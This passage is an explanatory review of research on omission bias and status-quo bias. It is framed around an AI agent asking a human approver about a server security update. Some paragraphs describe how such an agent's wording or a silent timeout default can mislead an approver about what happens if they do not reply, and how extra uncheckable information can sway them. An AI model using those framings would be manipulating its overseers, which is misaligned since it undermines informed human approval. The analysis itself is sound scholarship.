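# Omission bias and the framing of a proposal as action or inaction

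## The same plan as an action, a default or a way to avoid a risk

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting, or to choose accordingly. A parent may show it by refusing a vaccine whose side effects are rarer than the equally serious illness it prevents. Status-quo bias is the related tendency to favour an option because it is already in place. Psychologists and economists have studied both since the 1980s, in questionnaires and in real choices about things like insurance and pensions.

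Both tendencies matter wherever one party (the proposer) writes a plan and another (the approver) has to accept or reject it. Either may be a person or an AI system. The proposer usually picks the wording, and often also picks what happens if the approver never answers. An AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on computer systems) is a proposer whenever it has to ask before a risky step.

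### One update, four descriptions

Suppose an AI agent looks after a hospital's servers and proposes a security update for one of them. Installing the update carries a 2% chance of a one-day outage, because new code sometimes conflicts with existing code. Skipping it carries a 5% chance of the same outage, because an attacker may exploit the hole that the update would close. Assume for now that both figures are accurate and that installing the update has no other drawbacks.

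The expected loss is then 0.02 days of service (about 29 minutes) with the update and 0.05 days (72 minutes) without it. Across a hundred such servers, we would expect about two outages if all were updated and about five if none were. An approver who cares about keeping the hospital running should want the update, however the agent describes it. The four descriptions below are all true. The last two are headlines above the question "Shall I install it?", with both figures printed underneath.

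| Wording | If the approver does nothing | Outage risk after silence | How the update appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall I install it?" | The server stays unpatched | 5% | As an action to take |
| "It installs at 22:00 unless you stop it" | The update goes in | 2% | As the default |
| "Leaving the server unpatched carries a 5% risk" | The server stays unpatched | 5% | As a way to avoid a risk |
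| "Installing carries a 2% risk" | The server stays unpatched | 5% | As a source of risk |

The two headlines about risk change only the emphasis. If the approver falls asleep at 21:00 without answering, the server stays unpatched under either of them, as it does under the bare question. "It installs at 22:00 unless you stop it" describes a different arrangement, in which the server is patched if the approver doesn't answer.

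Silence can also mean that a person never made a decision. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, point out that outside the laboratory a decision maker "may not even recognize the potential for a choice". The wording cannot influence someone who has not opened the message, but the default still determines what happens to the server.

The wording of a request can also suggest a different default from the one that applies. The agent could write "Our standard practice is to install updates on the day of release" and still wait for a yes, so that the update sounds like the default but isn't installed if nobody replies. Or the screen could show "Shall I install it?" above a one-hour timer, with the update installed if nobody replies before the time runs out. An approver who reads only that question will be wrong about what happens if they ignore it. The question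 suggests a consent rule, under which the agent acts only after a yes, but the agent is following a veto rule, under which it acts unless the approver says no.

If more updates go in after a hospital switches from the bare question to the 22:00 notice, the rise may come entirely from people who never replied, so it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone came to think better of updates. If more go in after the headline changes from the 2% risk to the 5% risk, some approvers must have answered differently. A proposer who prints only one of the two figures changes more than the framing, because the approver then has less information.

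### Action, omission, status quo and default

An action, or commission, is doing something that changes what would otherwise happen. An omission is not doing it. The status quo is what is already in place when someone makes a choice, and the default is what happens if they do nothing. The default effect is the rise in an option's uptake when it becomes the default.

The status quo, the default and the result of inaction are often the same option. Under "Shall I install it?", the unpatched server is all three. Samuelson and Zeckhauser described the status quo alternative as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision", which combines inaction with keeping the current state. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, saw two separate claims in that phrase, that people like the current state and that they are reluctant to take the action that would change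 it.

Ritov and Baron separated the claims with stories about investors, two of which came from earlier work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Paul holds shares in one company, considers switching and does nothing. George switches. Ritov and Baron added Frank, whose investment manager asks whether he would object to a switch. Frank does not object, so his holding changes through an omission. Henry is asked a similar question and objects, so he preserves the status quo by acting.

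Two of the server messages can put an approver in the position of any of the four men. An approver who ignores "Shall I install it?" is in Paul's position, and one who says yes is in George's. An approver who ignores the 22:00 notice is in Frank's position, and one who stops the installation is in Henry's.

*Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) describes a person who is not on the organ donor register and receives a form that enrols them by default. Accepting the default would change their current status, so a preference for the status quo and a preference for the default would push them in opposite directions.

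The philosopher Jonathan Bennett noted that people can describe the same conduct positively or negatively, as staying home or as not going out. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) takes up his argument. Feldman and colleagues call action and inaction poorly defined concepts. In their example of investors with a failing project, either putting in more money or pulling out can count as the active choice.

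Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, avoid this problem by starting from what they call the default trajectory, the course of events that would follow if the decision-maker did nothing. Inaction means leaving that course alone, whatever it contains, so pressing "stop" at 21:55 is an action even though it prevents the installation. Whether something counts as an action also depends on whose conduct is in question. If the approver keeps quiet and the update goes in at 22:00, the installation is an action by the agent but an omission by the approver.

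Omission bias is different from the "omission error" studied in research on automation. An omission error happens when an operator misses an event because the machine did not flag it. For example, a technician who relies on monitoring software may miss a failing disk that the software did not detect. This technician has not weighed acting against not acting, whereas omission bias concerns people who know they have a choice.

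### The mirrored pair

An approver who says no to "Shall I install the update?" may care about the server or may just prefer to leave things alone. Asking again with the default reversed helps distinguish the two. In this version, the update is already due to run at 22:00, and the question is "Shall I stop the installation?"

Somebody who wants the update will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and somebody who thinks it is a mistake will do the reverse. An approver who says no to both leaves the server unpatched in the first case, with a 5% risk, and patched in the second, with a 2% risk, so whoever set the default has in effect chosen between them. Two versions of a choice are a mirrored pair if they have the same possible outcomes but doing nothing leads to opposite results. Answering yes to both is also inconsistent and may be a sign of action bias, the habit of favouring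 action even when it doesn't improve the expected result.

Lee and colleagues test language models with pairs of scenarios that present the same choice as an action or as a default. In one pair, a friend can end the suffering of a badly injured deer by killing it. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the model has to say whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model has to say whether to intervene. A model that answers no both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second, and Lee and colleagues score that pattern as omission bias. A medical example illustrates their concern about practice. A model might advise letting an operation proceed if it is already scheduled but advise against arranging it if it is not, even though the patient's condition and risks are the same.

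In pairs like these, "no" means inaction in both versions, so a preference for the word would look the same as a preference for inaction. Asking "Shall I leave the server as it is?" would help separate the two, since answering "no" would then call for action. The distinction has some practical importance, because in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas even where the physical action stayed the same.

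### When a preference for inaction is a bias

Samuelson and Zeckhauser take their benchmark from the standard theory of rational choice, in which only features that bear on a person's preferences should influence the decision. The order of the options and their labels, including "status quo", should therefore not matter. Ritov and Baron similarly argue about action that if our goals concern future outcomes, the present state and the means of reaching an outcome are irrelevant, except where they affect those goals.

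For an experiment, that means holding many things constant. Spranca and colleagues compared acts and omissions with the same intentions, outcomes and knowledge, where the difference in effort was trivial and autonomy and precedent gave no reason to treat the two differently. They did this because, in everyday life, people often fail to act through ignorance, while harmful acts usually involve more effort and worse motives, which is a fair reason to judge them more severely. The bias is judging acts more severely even when those reasons don't apply. For the server, equal treatment requires the same outage, the same knowledge of its probability and the same single click for either choice.

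Under those conditions omission bias can take three forms, which Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, set apart:

- People may judge the same bad outcome more harshly when it followed from an act. A hospital board that blames a manager more for an outage after installing than for an identical outage after leaving the server alone does this.
- They may prefer a more harmful omission to a less harmful act within one choice. Refusing the update, and so taking 5% over 2%, is a case.
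- They may lean towards the omission when the options are equally attractive overall and each is better in one respect. That could happen if the update made the server safer and also slower.

Some philosophers reject the benchmark because they hold that doing harm is worse in itself than allowing it. Baron and Ritov concede that the preference for omission often survives when people are aware of it, but they still call it a bias because it keeps people from achieving their goals. The dispute depends on whether those goals concern outcomes alone. It matters less for the server than for a case like shooting one prisoner to stop a dictator from shooting ten, because the outage would be an accident whichever option is chosen, and it would hit the same hospital.

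In practice the conditions seldom hold exactly, and reluctance can then be sound, most simply because switching has costs. The update cuts the chance of an outage by three percentage points, so if a day's outage costs £100,000, installing it saves £3,000 on average. If installation costs more than that in staff time and lost service, the approver is better off refusing.

Irreversibility can justify waiting. Samuelson and Zeckhauser list investments that cannot be fully undone among the costs that rationally support the status quo. Suppose the update cannot be removed once it is installed, the 2% is the chance that it clashes with the hospital's records software, and other hospitals will have found any such clash within a week. Suppose also that the 5% risk of leaving the server alone is spread evenly over four weeks. Waiting one week carries a risk of about 1.25%. After that, the hospital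 installs the update if no clash has been reported, and otherwise carries the remaining 3.75% risk. The total risk is about 1.3%, compared with 2% for installing tonight.

Doubt about the figures can work in the same direction, but only if the approver doubts the figure for installing more than the figure for leaving the server alone. An approver who sees a one-in-four chance that the agent has misjudged the update, and that the true risk of installing is 15%, should put that risk at 5.25% and decline, because the agent's figure for leaving the server alone is 5%. But if the approver thinks the 5% figure is just as likely to be 15% in reality, the risk of inaction rises to 7.5% and installing is again the safer choice. Doubt favours the status quo when the approver knows it better than the alternative, for instance after years of running the server without trouble.

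A mirrored pair can rule out some of these explanations. The cost of the installation and distrust of the 2% are reasons not to have the update at all, so an approver with either concern should say no to installing it and yes to stopping it. Those concerns cannot explain a no to both questions, but other reasons can. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that people may sensibly keep an existing choice on the assumption that somebody once had good grounds for it. An approver may likewise take a scheduled installation as a sign that the IT department has already checked the update. Two noes count as omission bias only if the approver knows that the schedule is not evidence in the update's favor.

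## How people judge harm done and harm allowed

A mirrored pair shows what someone would choose. In many experiments on omission bias, participants instead judge how wrong it was for another person to cause a harm by acting, or to allow the same harm by not acting. These judgments matter for approval because approvers are accountable to other people. Someone who expects more blame for an outage after saying yes than after not replying has a reason not to reply, whatever the risks of each choice.

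### The tennis player and the witness

Spranca and colleagues published the six classic experiments in 1991. In the first, 57 University of Pennsylvania students read about John West, a good club tennis player who has reached a tournament final against the professional Ivan Lendl. The winner gets $20,000 and the loser $10,000. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it.

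The story has six endings. In one, John recommends the house dressing before Ivan has chosen, and Ivan orders it. In another, Ivan orders Italian dressing and John talks him into changing to the house dressing. In the omission ending, Ivan picks the house dressing by himself, and John, who knows that a warning would stop him, says nothing. In all three, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins the match. The other three endings repeat these, except that Ivan wins anyway.

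In the other story, Ellen sees Lyle, who lives in her town, fail to stop at a junction and cause a collision with Peter, a visitor from another state. She wants to protect Lyle, so she either tells the police that Peter failed to stop or tells them nothing. In some endings the police fine Peter, and in others they fine Lyle.

The students rated the morality of each ending from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100 and wrote down their reasons. Spranca and colleagues paid them by the hour, so nobody gained by hurrying, and presented the endings side by side to make clear that John wanted the same thing in all of them. Someone who read only one ending might well assume John was more determined if he made the recommendation than if he stayed silent.

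In the tennis story, 37 students (65%) rated John's silence as less bad than either recommendation, and one did the reverse. In the witness story, 39 (68%) rated Ellen's silence as less bad than her lie, and nobody did the reverse. To be cautious, Spranca and colleagues recorded no difference when a student justified the gap by saying that the silent person meant less harm. Among the students who did distinguish, the gap averaged 28 points out of 100 and ranged from 1 to 70. When the students imagined themselves as jurors in a suit by Ivan against John, 34 would make John pay more after a recommendation than after silence, 14 would make him pay the same, and none would make him pay more after silence.

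Most of the students who judged silence more leniently gave causation as their reason. In the tennis story, 26 of these students answered the questions about causation clearly, and 22 of them said that John played a larger part in the outcome when he spoke and that this justified their ratings. One wrote that John had not planted the seed but only let it grow. Others appealed to responsibility (Ivan should have asked what was in the dressing) or to rights (Ellen was entitled to mind her own business), and one wrote, "Choosing to do nothing isn't really immoral." Students who saw no difference tended to cite John's intention, which was the same in both cases, or Ellen's duty to report the truth.

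Spranca and colleagues then made the intentions harder to tell apart. In the new version, John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself, so John keeps quiet. Thirty-three of 36 participants agreed that John was trying to bring about the same thing either way, but 10 of those 33 still called the recommendation more immoral. For Ellen the figure was 5 of 33. Both figures are far below the earlier two-thirds, though intention may not explain the whole fall, because the new questionnaire also left out how things ended and asked outright whether the two endings were equally immoral.

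In another story, Sam, a mechanic who wishes nobody ill, is alone in a train yard when he sees a train rolling towards a group of workers. He could switch it onto a track where other men are working. Of 32 people who gave usable rankings, 21 thought it worse to switch the train away from two men and towards three than to let it run on towards three. None thought the opposite. When two men were left at risk instead of three, opinion split almost evenly, with 10 people ranking switching above leaving the train alone and 9 ranking it below. Sam lost more credit for a harmful act than he gained for a helpful one. If people simply reacted more strongly to acts, or read stronger intentions into them, they should have given him more praise as well as more blame.

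In the fourth experiment, 48 people made decisions while imagining themselves as a physician, a patient or a public health official facing an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure would prevent that but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In control cases, the two percentages were swapped. Participants rated both options on a scale from −100 to 100, and acts scored 16 points lower than omissions on average. Risk had a much larger effect, with the lower-risk option scoring about 103 points higher than the higher-risk one across all the cases. In 19 of 144 comparisons (13%), participants preferred doing nothing at a 20% risk to treating at a 15% risk. When treatment was the riskier option, they preferred it in only 3 of 144 comparisons.

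The medical cases resemble the hospital server more closely than the tennis story does, because they state the risks in numbers and the same patient bears the harm either way. They suggest that a clear difference in risk overcomes most people's reluctance to act. Spranca and colleagues themselves note that most participants in most of their experiments drew no distinction between acts and omissions.

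### How large the effect is

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, collected ratings from 332 volunteers on a website. The study used six pairs of dilemmas, and the two dilemmas in each pair differed only in whether the harm came from an act or an omission. In one pair, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar. The man's body slows the boxcar, which saves five people. In the matching dilemma, Jeff chooses not to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling. Participants rated each dilemma on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

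Participants rated the act as less permissible, on average, in all six pairs. The average gap ranged from a quarter of a point to 1.7 points, or 0.13 to 0.84 standard deviations of the individual differences. Because the logic was identical in every pair, this sixfold range means that the details of a story greatly affect the size of the gap.

Cushman and colleagues then showed participants pairs of stories in which they had judged the act more harshly and asked them why. In 81% of the explanations, people pointed to a difference between the stories that could account for their ratings, nearly always that one person had acted and the other had not. They did so in only 32% of cases for another pattern, judging harm as worse when it is the means to a goal than when it is a side effect. Some participants may have worked out the reason only when asked. Participants denied that the two stories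 differed morally in only 2% of explanations.

One doubt about this work is that readers who compare an act and an omission side by side can see what the experimenter has varied, whereas in everyday life people usually hear one version of events. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore reran the tennis and witness stories, showing each person only one ending of each. They recruited 313 Americans online, preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, and required participants to answer comprehension questions correctly before giving ratings.

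People still judged the act more harshly than the omission. When John won the match, his recommendation scored 78 out of 100 for immorality on average and his silence 64. The table gives the gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual ratings. Positive numbers mean a higher rating for the act.

| What participants rated | Tennis player | Witness |
|---|---|---|
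| Immorality | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Compensation owed to the victim | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Whether the person understood the effect of their behaviour | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Whether the person intended it | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Whether the person regrets it | −0.18 | −0.26 |

The gaps of 0.21 for the witness's understanding and −0.18 for the tennis player's regret are small enough to be compatible with no effect. Jamison and colleagues estimate that the original gaps in immorality were 1.21 and 1.46, so theirs are about a third of the size. That comparison is rough. The 1991 paper gave no averages for those ratings, so they had to reconstruct the figures from counts of who rated which ending worse. People who see both endings together also have more opportunity to emphasize the difference.

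*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2021) is a preregistered meta-analysis that statistically averages results from 13 articles. Across 49 effects in 21 samples, the overall omission bias was g = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The bias was stronger in judgements of morality and blame than in decisions.

Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a small correction for small samples. Individual immorality ratings in the replication of the tennis story had a standard deviation of about 25 points, so a g of 0.45 is a gap of about 11 points out of 100. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen person who read about the act will judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person who read about the omission about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At the two ends of the interval, the figure is 54% and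 71%. So many people who read about the omission condemn it more strongly than many people who read about the act.

The interval describes uncertainty about the average, and the results of single studies vary much more widely. Yeung, Yay and Feldman reported in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, a poster on an earlier version of the analysis, that about 94% of the variation between results was beyond what sampling chance would produce. Some studies, including work on vaccination, had found almost no effect or the opposite one. The average on the poster was 0.80. Both versions covered the same number of samples and articles, so the drop to 0.45 presumably came from how the team calculated or combined the effects. The published figure is the one to use, but an average that nearly halved between versions is an unreliable guide to any particular case.

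Some tests detected publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave null ones unpublished, while others did not. The effect remained after most corrections for this bias. The team also found signs of four moderators, or conditions that strengthen or weaken the asymmetry: whether the person had a responsible role, whether the judgement concerned oneself or others, the type of outcome, and the design of the study. With 21 samples, the moderator results varied between statistical models, and the team calls them inconclusive.

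Whether a study shows participants one version or both matters for approval, because an approver usually sees one request and never the opposite version. The poster reports a larger effect when participants compare both versions and a medium one when they see only one. The findings of Bartels (2008) seem to conflict with this. When people in his studies evaluated both choices at once, the total amount of harm influenced their approval, but whether the harm was done or allowed did not. The conflict may come from differences between the stories. John's and Ellen's victims suffer the same harm either way, so a reader who compares the endings can distinguish them only by how the harm happens. When one choice does more harm than the other, a direct comparison makes that difference easy to see, as the percentages did for most people in the medical cases.

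### Why acts look worse

The best-supported explanation is that people see acts as causes and omissions as something less. In their fifth experiment, Spranca and colleagues separated causation from action with a scenario about a soldier who wants to avoid a difficult mission and so lets a radio message go missing. In one version, the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it. In another, he happens to be standing in the message's path and does not move. Both are omissions, but only in the first version would the message have been lost if he had been somewhere else. Fourteen of 27 participants judged the soldier who stood in the way more harshly, and nobody judged him more leniently. The count was the same for two acts that differed in the same way.

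One question people ask is whether the harm would have happened without the person. In the server example, this favours an approver who ignores the notice "It installs at 22:00 unless you stop it". The installation would have gone ahead if the approver had been on holiday, and the agent is an obvious alternative cause. An approver who answered yes to "Shall I install it?" has no such excuse after an outage. Spranca and colleagues think this is the wrong question for anybody who was present and knew. In their view, a decision should be judged by whether another available option would have led to a different outcome, and an approver who could have stopped the installation had one.

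Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between acts and omissions also affects non-moral judgements, and their evidence suggests that it affects moral judgements through these. In their replication, Jamison and colleagues measured causation with the statement "John understood that his behavior would affect Ivan in the way that it did", which is mostly about what John knew. They found only small differences on this measure, but people could fully agree with the statement in every version and still think that John caused less by keeping quiet.

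Harmful acts probably look worse than harmful omissions in ordinary life partly because they seem more intentional, but this cannot be the whole explanation. A person who acts has plainly made up their mind, whereas one who does nothing may have hesitated or not thought about it. In the replication, where participants could not compare endings, they read more intention into the acts, most of all into Ellen's lie. However, nearly everyone who read that John was about to speak agreed that his intention was the same either way, and almost a third of them still condemned the recommendation more.

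Norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, holds that people react more strongly to a bad result when something unusual led to it, because the usual alternative comes easily to mind. As Feldman and colleagues recount, people think a driver who has an accident on an unfamiliar route will feel worse than one who has it on the regular way home. By the same reasoning, people react more strongly to a harmful act when doing nothing is normal.

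The theory predicts that a departure from normality should amplify praise as well as blame, but the rankings in the train yard case only partly support this. Fourteen of the 32 rankings fitted some amplification, but 12 people marked down harmful acts without giving equal credit to helpful ones, and only one showed the opposite imbalance. Baron and Ritov likewise found that when the outcome was the worse one, people always judged acts that led to it as worse than omissions that did, while for the better outcome the gap shrank or reversed. They also found an overall lean towards omission in most of their experiments, which amplification alone would not produce.

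The other prediction is that the asymmetry should weaken or reverse where people expect action. This happens with regret. Feldman and colleagues describe experiments in which a previous loss made a change the expected response, and people then attributed as much regret to inaction as to action, or more. Similarly, an engineer whose job is to install security updates would depart from the norm by ignoring one. The meta-analysis also contains signs that a responsible role matters, which fits this prediction, but they are too weak to settle it. The regret ratings in the replication give little support to either theory. Participants thought that the silent John and Ellen regretted their behaviour more, the reverse of the usual finding, but they may have assumed that people who lie outright feel no remorse.

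Another explanation is that people blame omissions less because accusing someone is risky unless others back the accusation, and an omission usually leaves weaker evidence than an act. DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban tested this in 2011 with stories in which a person who could have rescued a victim instead presses a button that has no effect on the victim but records the decision not to help. Participants condemned that person as severely as one who directly caused the death. If the same holds for approvals, a manager who clicks "Decline" is less protected from blame than one who never replies, even though the server stays unpatched in both cases.

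Spranca and colleagues had found little sign that evidence affects these judgments. In one of their stories, somebody pockets $20 of another shopper's change, either in plain view or unnoticeably, and only 4 of 27 participants thought the visible theft was worse. The two results are compatible if people look for proof that the person made a choice. Taking the money proves a choice even when nobody is watching, while staying silent does not, because the person might have overlooked the matter.

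People also seem to anticipate these judgements. *The omission strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) argues that the way people judge others explains how they choose for themselves. In an economic game where one player could take money from another by acting or by failing to act, players chose the omission more often when a third person could punish them. On this account, an approver who lets a message lapse may understand the risks and be protecting themselves. Printing the two percentages more clearly would then do little, though it might help more to hold the approver responsible for an outage whether it resulted from action or inaction.

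### Whether the distinction is a mistake

Calling the pattern a bias implies that the people who show it are wrong. The philosopher James Rachels made a famous case for that view in 1975, using the example of two men who will each inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in his bath. Jones comes in planning to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown, ready to push him under if necessary. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith. The story in which John is about to recommend the dressing has the same structure, and most participants judged John as Rachels judged Jones.

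Defenders of the distinction have two main replies. Shelly Kagan pointed out that a factor can matter in some cases without making a difference in all of them, so a pair of equally wicked men does not prove that doing and allowing are always equivalent. Warren Quinn argued in 1989 that a person's life and body belong to that person, who would have no real say over them if others could kill that person whenever it did slightly more good elsewhere. He concluded that the right not to be harmed must be stronger than the right to be helped. Rejecting the distinction is also very demanding. If allowing a death were as bad as causing one, people who spend money on holidays that could have gone to famine relief would be morally close to killers.

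Spranca and colleagues think that people who can truly help have as much obligation to do so as to avoid harm. They suspect that the distinction between doing and allowing harm appeals to people partly because it excuses them from helping, and they add that philosophers' intuitions about cases are subject to the same psychological influences as anyone else's. But they concede, following the philosopher R. M. Hare, that people might in principle judge better overall by keeping to the distinction than by trying to reason without it, although they can offer no plausible reason for this.

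How much of this applies to an approver depends on who bears the harm. Quinn's defence concerns harming one person to benefit others. It could vindicate somebody who refuses to drop a man in front of a boxcar, and it might justify some of the harsher ratings of Evan. It doesn't support a patient who prefers a 20% risk of brain damage to a 15% risk because the lower one comes from treatment. Nobody's rights are at stake when patients choose for themselves, and the worse option leaves them worse off. The server decision is like the patient's, because the hospital bears the risk either way. But if installing the update protected the hospital by shifting the risk of an outage onto a neighbouring clinic, an approver could refuse it on principle, and calling the refusal omission bias would assume without argument that the principle is wrong.

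Judging whom to blame can also differ from judging which option to choose. Spranca and colleagues allow that a harmful act may be better evidence of bad character than a harmful omission, so someone deciding whether to trust John in future may have good reason to treat the two differently. That does not give a hospital board grounds to blame a manager who installed an update in good faith, because neither installing it nor leaving it out shows any wish to do harm.

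### When the actor is a machine

All the actors so far are people, but in the server example an AI agent may be the one that installs or waits. Malle and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, compared human and robot actors in two online experiments with 316 participants. A runaway train in a coal mine threatens several miners, and either a repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more for failing to do so. They blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, although they generally thought diverting it was permissible.

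That would fit norm theory if people regard intervening as a robot's job, so that a robot that stands by departs from what they expect. But diverting the train kills one person and saves several, whereas John's recommendation and his silence do equal harm. People may blame the robot more partly because they believe machines ought to calculate, and the experiments don't show how people would judge a machine whose act and omission ended equally badly. If the result carried over to software, an agent would face more criticism than a human technician for leaving a known hole unpatched, while its human approver would still have the ordinary reason to keep quiet.

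## Choice experiments that separate inaction from the status quo

In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban distinguish judging other people's omissions from the related phenomenon of choosing omissions oneself. Someone deciding whether to approve a proposal is making a choice, so experiments in which participants choose are more relevant here than experiments in which they judge others.

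### The vaccination task

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine costing $2 a child prevents it completely, but the side effects kill some children, not necessarily those the disease would have killed. The students saw a table of possible death rates from the vaccine, from 0 to 9 in 10,000, with the net fall in deaths and the cost per life saved at each rate. They gave the highest rate at which they thought the government should still make vaccination compulsory.

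Anyone who cares only about how many children die should answer 9, because even then the programme saves one child in every 10,000. Only 9% of the students answered 9 or 10, while 57% gave a limit between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no deaths from the vaccine. The other six students gave no usable answer. A student who set the limit at 5 would turn down a vaccine that kills 6 children in 10,000, even though the disease kills 10.

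In a second experiment, students marked the vaccine death rates at which they would vaccinate their own one-year-old against a flu that kills 10 in 10,000, and the rates at which they would support a law requiring vaccination. The highest rate they accepted averaged about 5.5 in 10,000 for their own child and 5.8 for the law. On average, they counted one death from the vaccine as nearly two from the flu. Expense does not explain this, because raising the price from $2 to $10 in the first experiment changed almost nobody's answer.

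The students' answers did change with the explanation of why vaccinated children might die. When the students read that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted the maximum risk, up from 9%. In another version, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so a vaccinated child could still die of flu, and the average limit for the student's own child rose from 5.5 to 7.1. Neither version let a parent think that the vaccine had killed a child who would otherwise have lived. One student who declined the vaccine in a pilot study wrote that if the child died of it, "I would be more responsible for his death".

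Ritov and Baron also lowered the limit without changing any risk. They told students that 100 in every 10,000 children were susceptible to the side effects, that no test could identify them, and that every stated death rate already took this into account. The average limit for the student's own child fell to 4.4, and to 3.2 when they added that the susceptible children had too much of a certain chemical in their bodies. When they instead described a similar group of children susceptible to the flu, the average stayed at 5.5.

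This information was no use to a parent, who could not find out which group the child belonged to. If the same thing happens with software, an agent could make an approver less willing to install an update by adding to an accurate 2% figure that the update conflicts with a hardware fault nobody can check for. Saying the same about the attack would do little to make the approver more willing.

### The dispute over the task

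Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that this research had not shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias. They gave questionnaires to 103 students and 192 other adults. A clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate when the disease and the vaccine carried balanced risks, which is when a general preference for inaction should be easiest to see. In two further experiments, they found problems with the earlier measures that could have made it look as if most people opposed vaccination when they did not.

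The answer scale in the vaccination task can make people look biased toward omission when they are not. It stops at 10, where the vaccine is as dangerous as the disease. Somebody who would vaccinate even at 12 can only answer 10, while somebody who leans the other way can answer as low as 0. Careless answers, misread instructions and a liking for the middle of a scale all look like omission bias, and no errors in the other direction can cancel them out. Ritov and Baron wrote that most of their participants showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, in which four out of five students answered below 9.

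In a 1994 study with a wider range of vaccine risks, Baron and Ritov asked 41 students how likely they would be to vaccinate a child against a flu that kills 10 in 10,000. The vaccines killed 1, 5, 9 or 13 in 10,000. About 20% would probably refuse the vaccine that kills 1, 34% the one that kills 5 and 51% the one that kills 9. Refusing the vaccine that kills 13 is safer, but 12% would probably accept it. Some students therefore erred towards action, but nearly three times as many would probably refuse a vaccine half as dangerous as the disease.

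Open-ended answers are harder to trust. In the last of the 1990 experiments, 40 students wrote down how many flu deaths per 100,000 they would require before accepting a vaccine that kills 10. The average was 2,584, or more than 250 flu deaths for each vaccine death. When the vaccine killed 1,000, the average was 10,693, a ratio of about 11. A single student who wrote 100,000, meaning that they would never vaccinate, would have added 2,500 to an average over 40 people. Ritov and Baron described an immense omission bias, but such averages are a poor measure of how reluctant a typical student was.

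Connolly and Reb proposed anticipated regret as another cause. In their data, people's intentions depended on how much regret they expected to feel if vaccinating or not vaccinating turned out badly. Avoiding regret led some people to vaccinate and others to refuse, and few mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices. On this account, an approver who imagines having to explain an attack on an unpatched server will install the update, while one who imagines having to explain an outage they caused by installing it will not. The students who worried about being responsible for a death may have been describing the same feeling, so regret could explain some of the refusals.

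In 2004, Baron and Ritov responded with *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, which reviewed the dispute and reported new data. They discussed the claim that people sometimes show action bias instead, and Prentice and Koehler's suggestion that some apparent omission bias is a preference for whatever is normal. Differences between individuals would reconcile much of the evidence. A majority can favour vaccinating when the vaccine and the disease are equally risky, while a minority refuses a vaccine half as dangerous as the disease. Ritov and Baron had pointed out in 1990 that a minority is enough to damage a vaccination programme.

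Feldman and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but see wide support for omission bias in moral judgements and outside vaccination, based partly on Feldman's own meta-analysis with Yeung and Yay. The vaccination experiments give good reason to think that some people will accept a larger risk to avoid causing harm themselves, but they do not reliably measure how many people will do so or how much more risk they will accept.

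### Keeping what is already in place

Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied the preference for the status quo. In one of their questions, a person inherits a large sum from a great-uncle and must invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some participants read that the inheritance was in cash, while others read that a large part of it was already in one of the four investments and that the tax and commission on any change would be insignificant. An investment was much more popular when the great-uncle had already made it.

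To show how large the advantage was, Samuelson and Zeckhauser projected their results onto an election. Two candidates who would split the vote evenly if both were new would get 59% and 41% if one were the incumbent. With four equally popular candidates, the incumbent would get 38.5% and each challenger 20.5%. If the same projection held for the inheritance, and the four investments were equally attractive to people who inherited cash, 385 of every 1,000 people would keep the investment their great-uncle had chosen, while 205 would pick that investment if he had put the money in one of the others.

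In 2021, Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the original questions in a preregistered study of about 600 Americans recruited online. The bias reappeared in the questions about a public budget, the inheritance and a choice between jobs, but they found little sign of it in the question about the colour of a new car. This may be because people already know which colours they like, though that explanation is a guess made after seeing the results. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had found a weaker bias where participants had stronger preferences.

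The replication makes it fairly safe to say that people favour an option described as already in place. It does not show whether they are attached to that option or just reluctant to act, since either could lead them to leave the money where the great-uncle put it.

### When the status quo changes unless someone acts

In 1992, Ritov and Baron tried to find out whether people favor inaction or the status quo. They needed cases in which the current state would end if nobody did anything, so they used the investors Frank, who loses his old shares by not objecting, and Henry, who keeps his by objecting. Together with Paul, who keeps his shares by doing nothing, and George, who acts to switch his, they cover all four combinations of action or inaction with change or no change.

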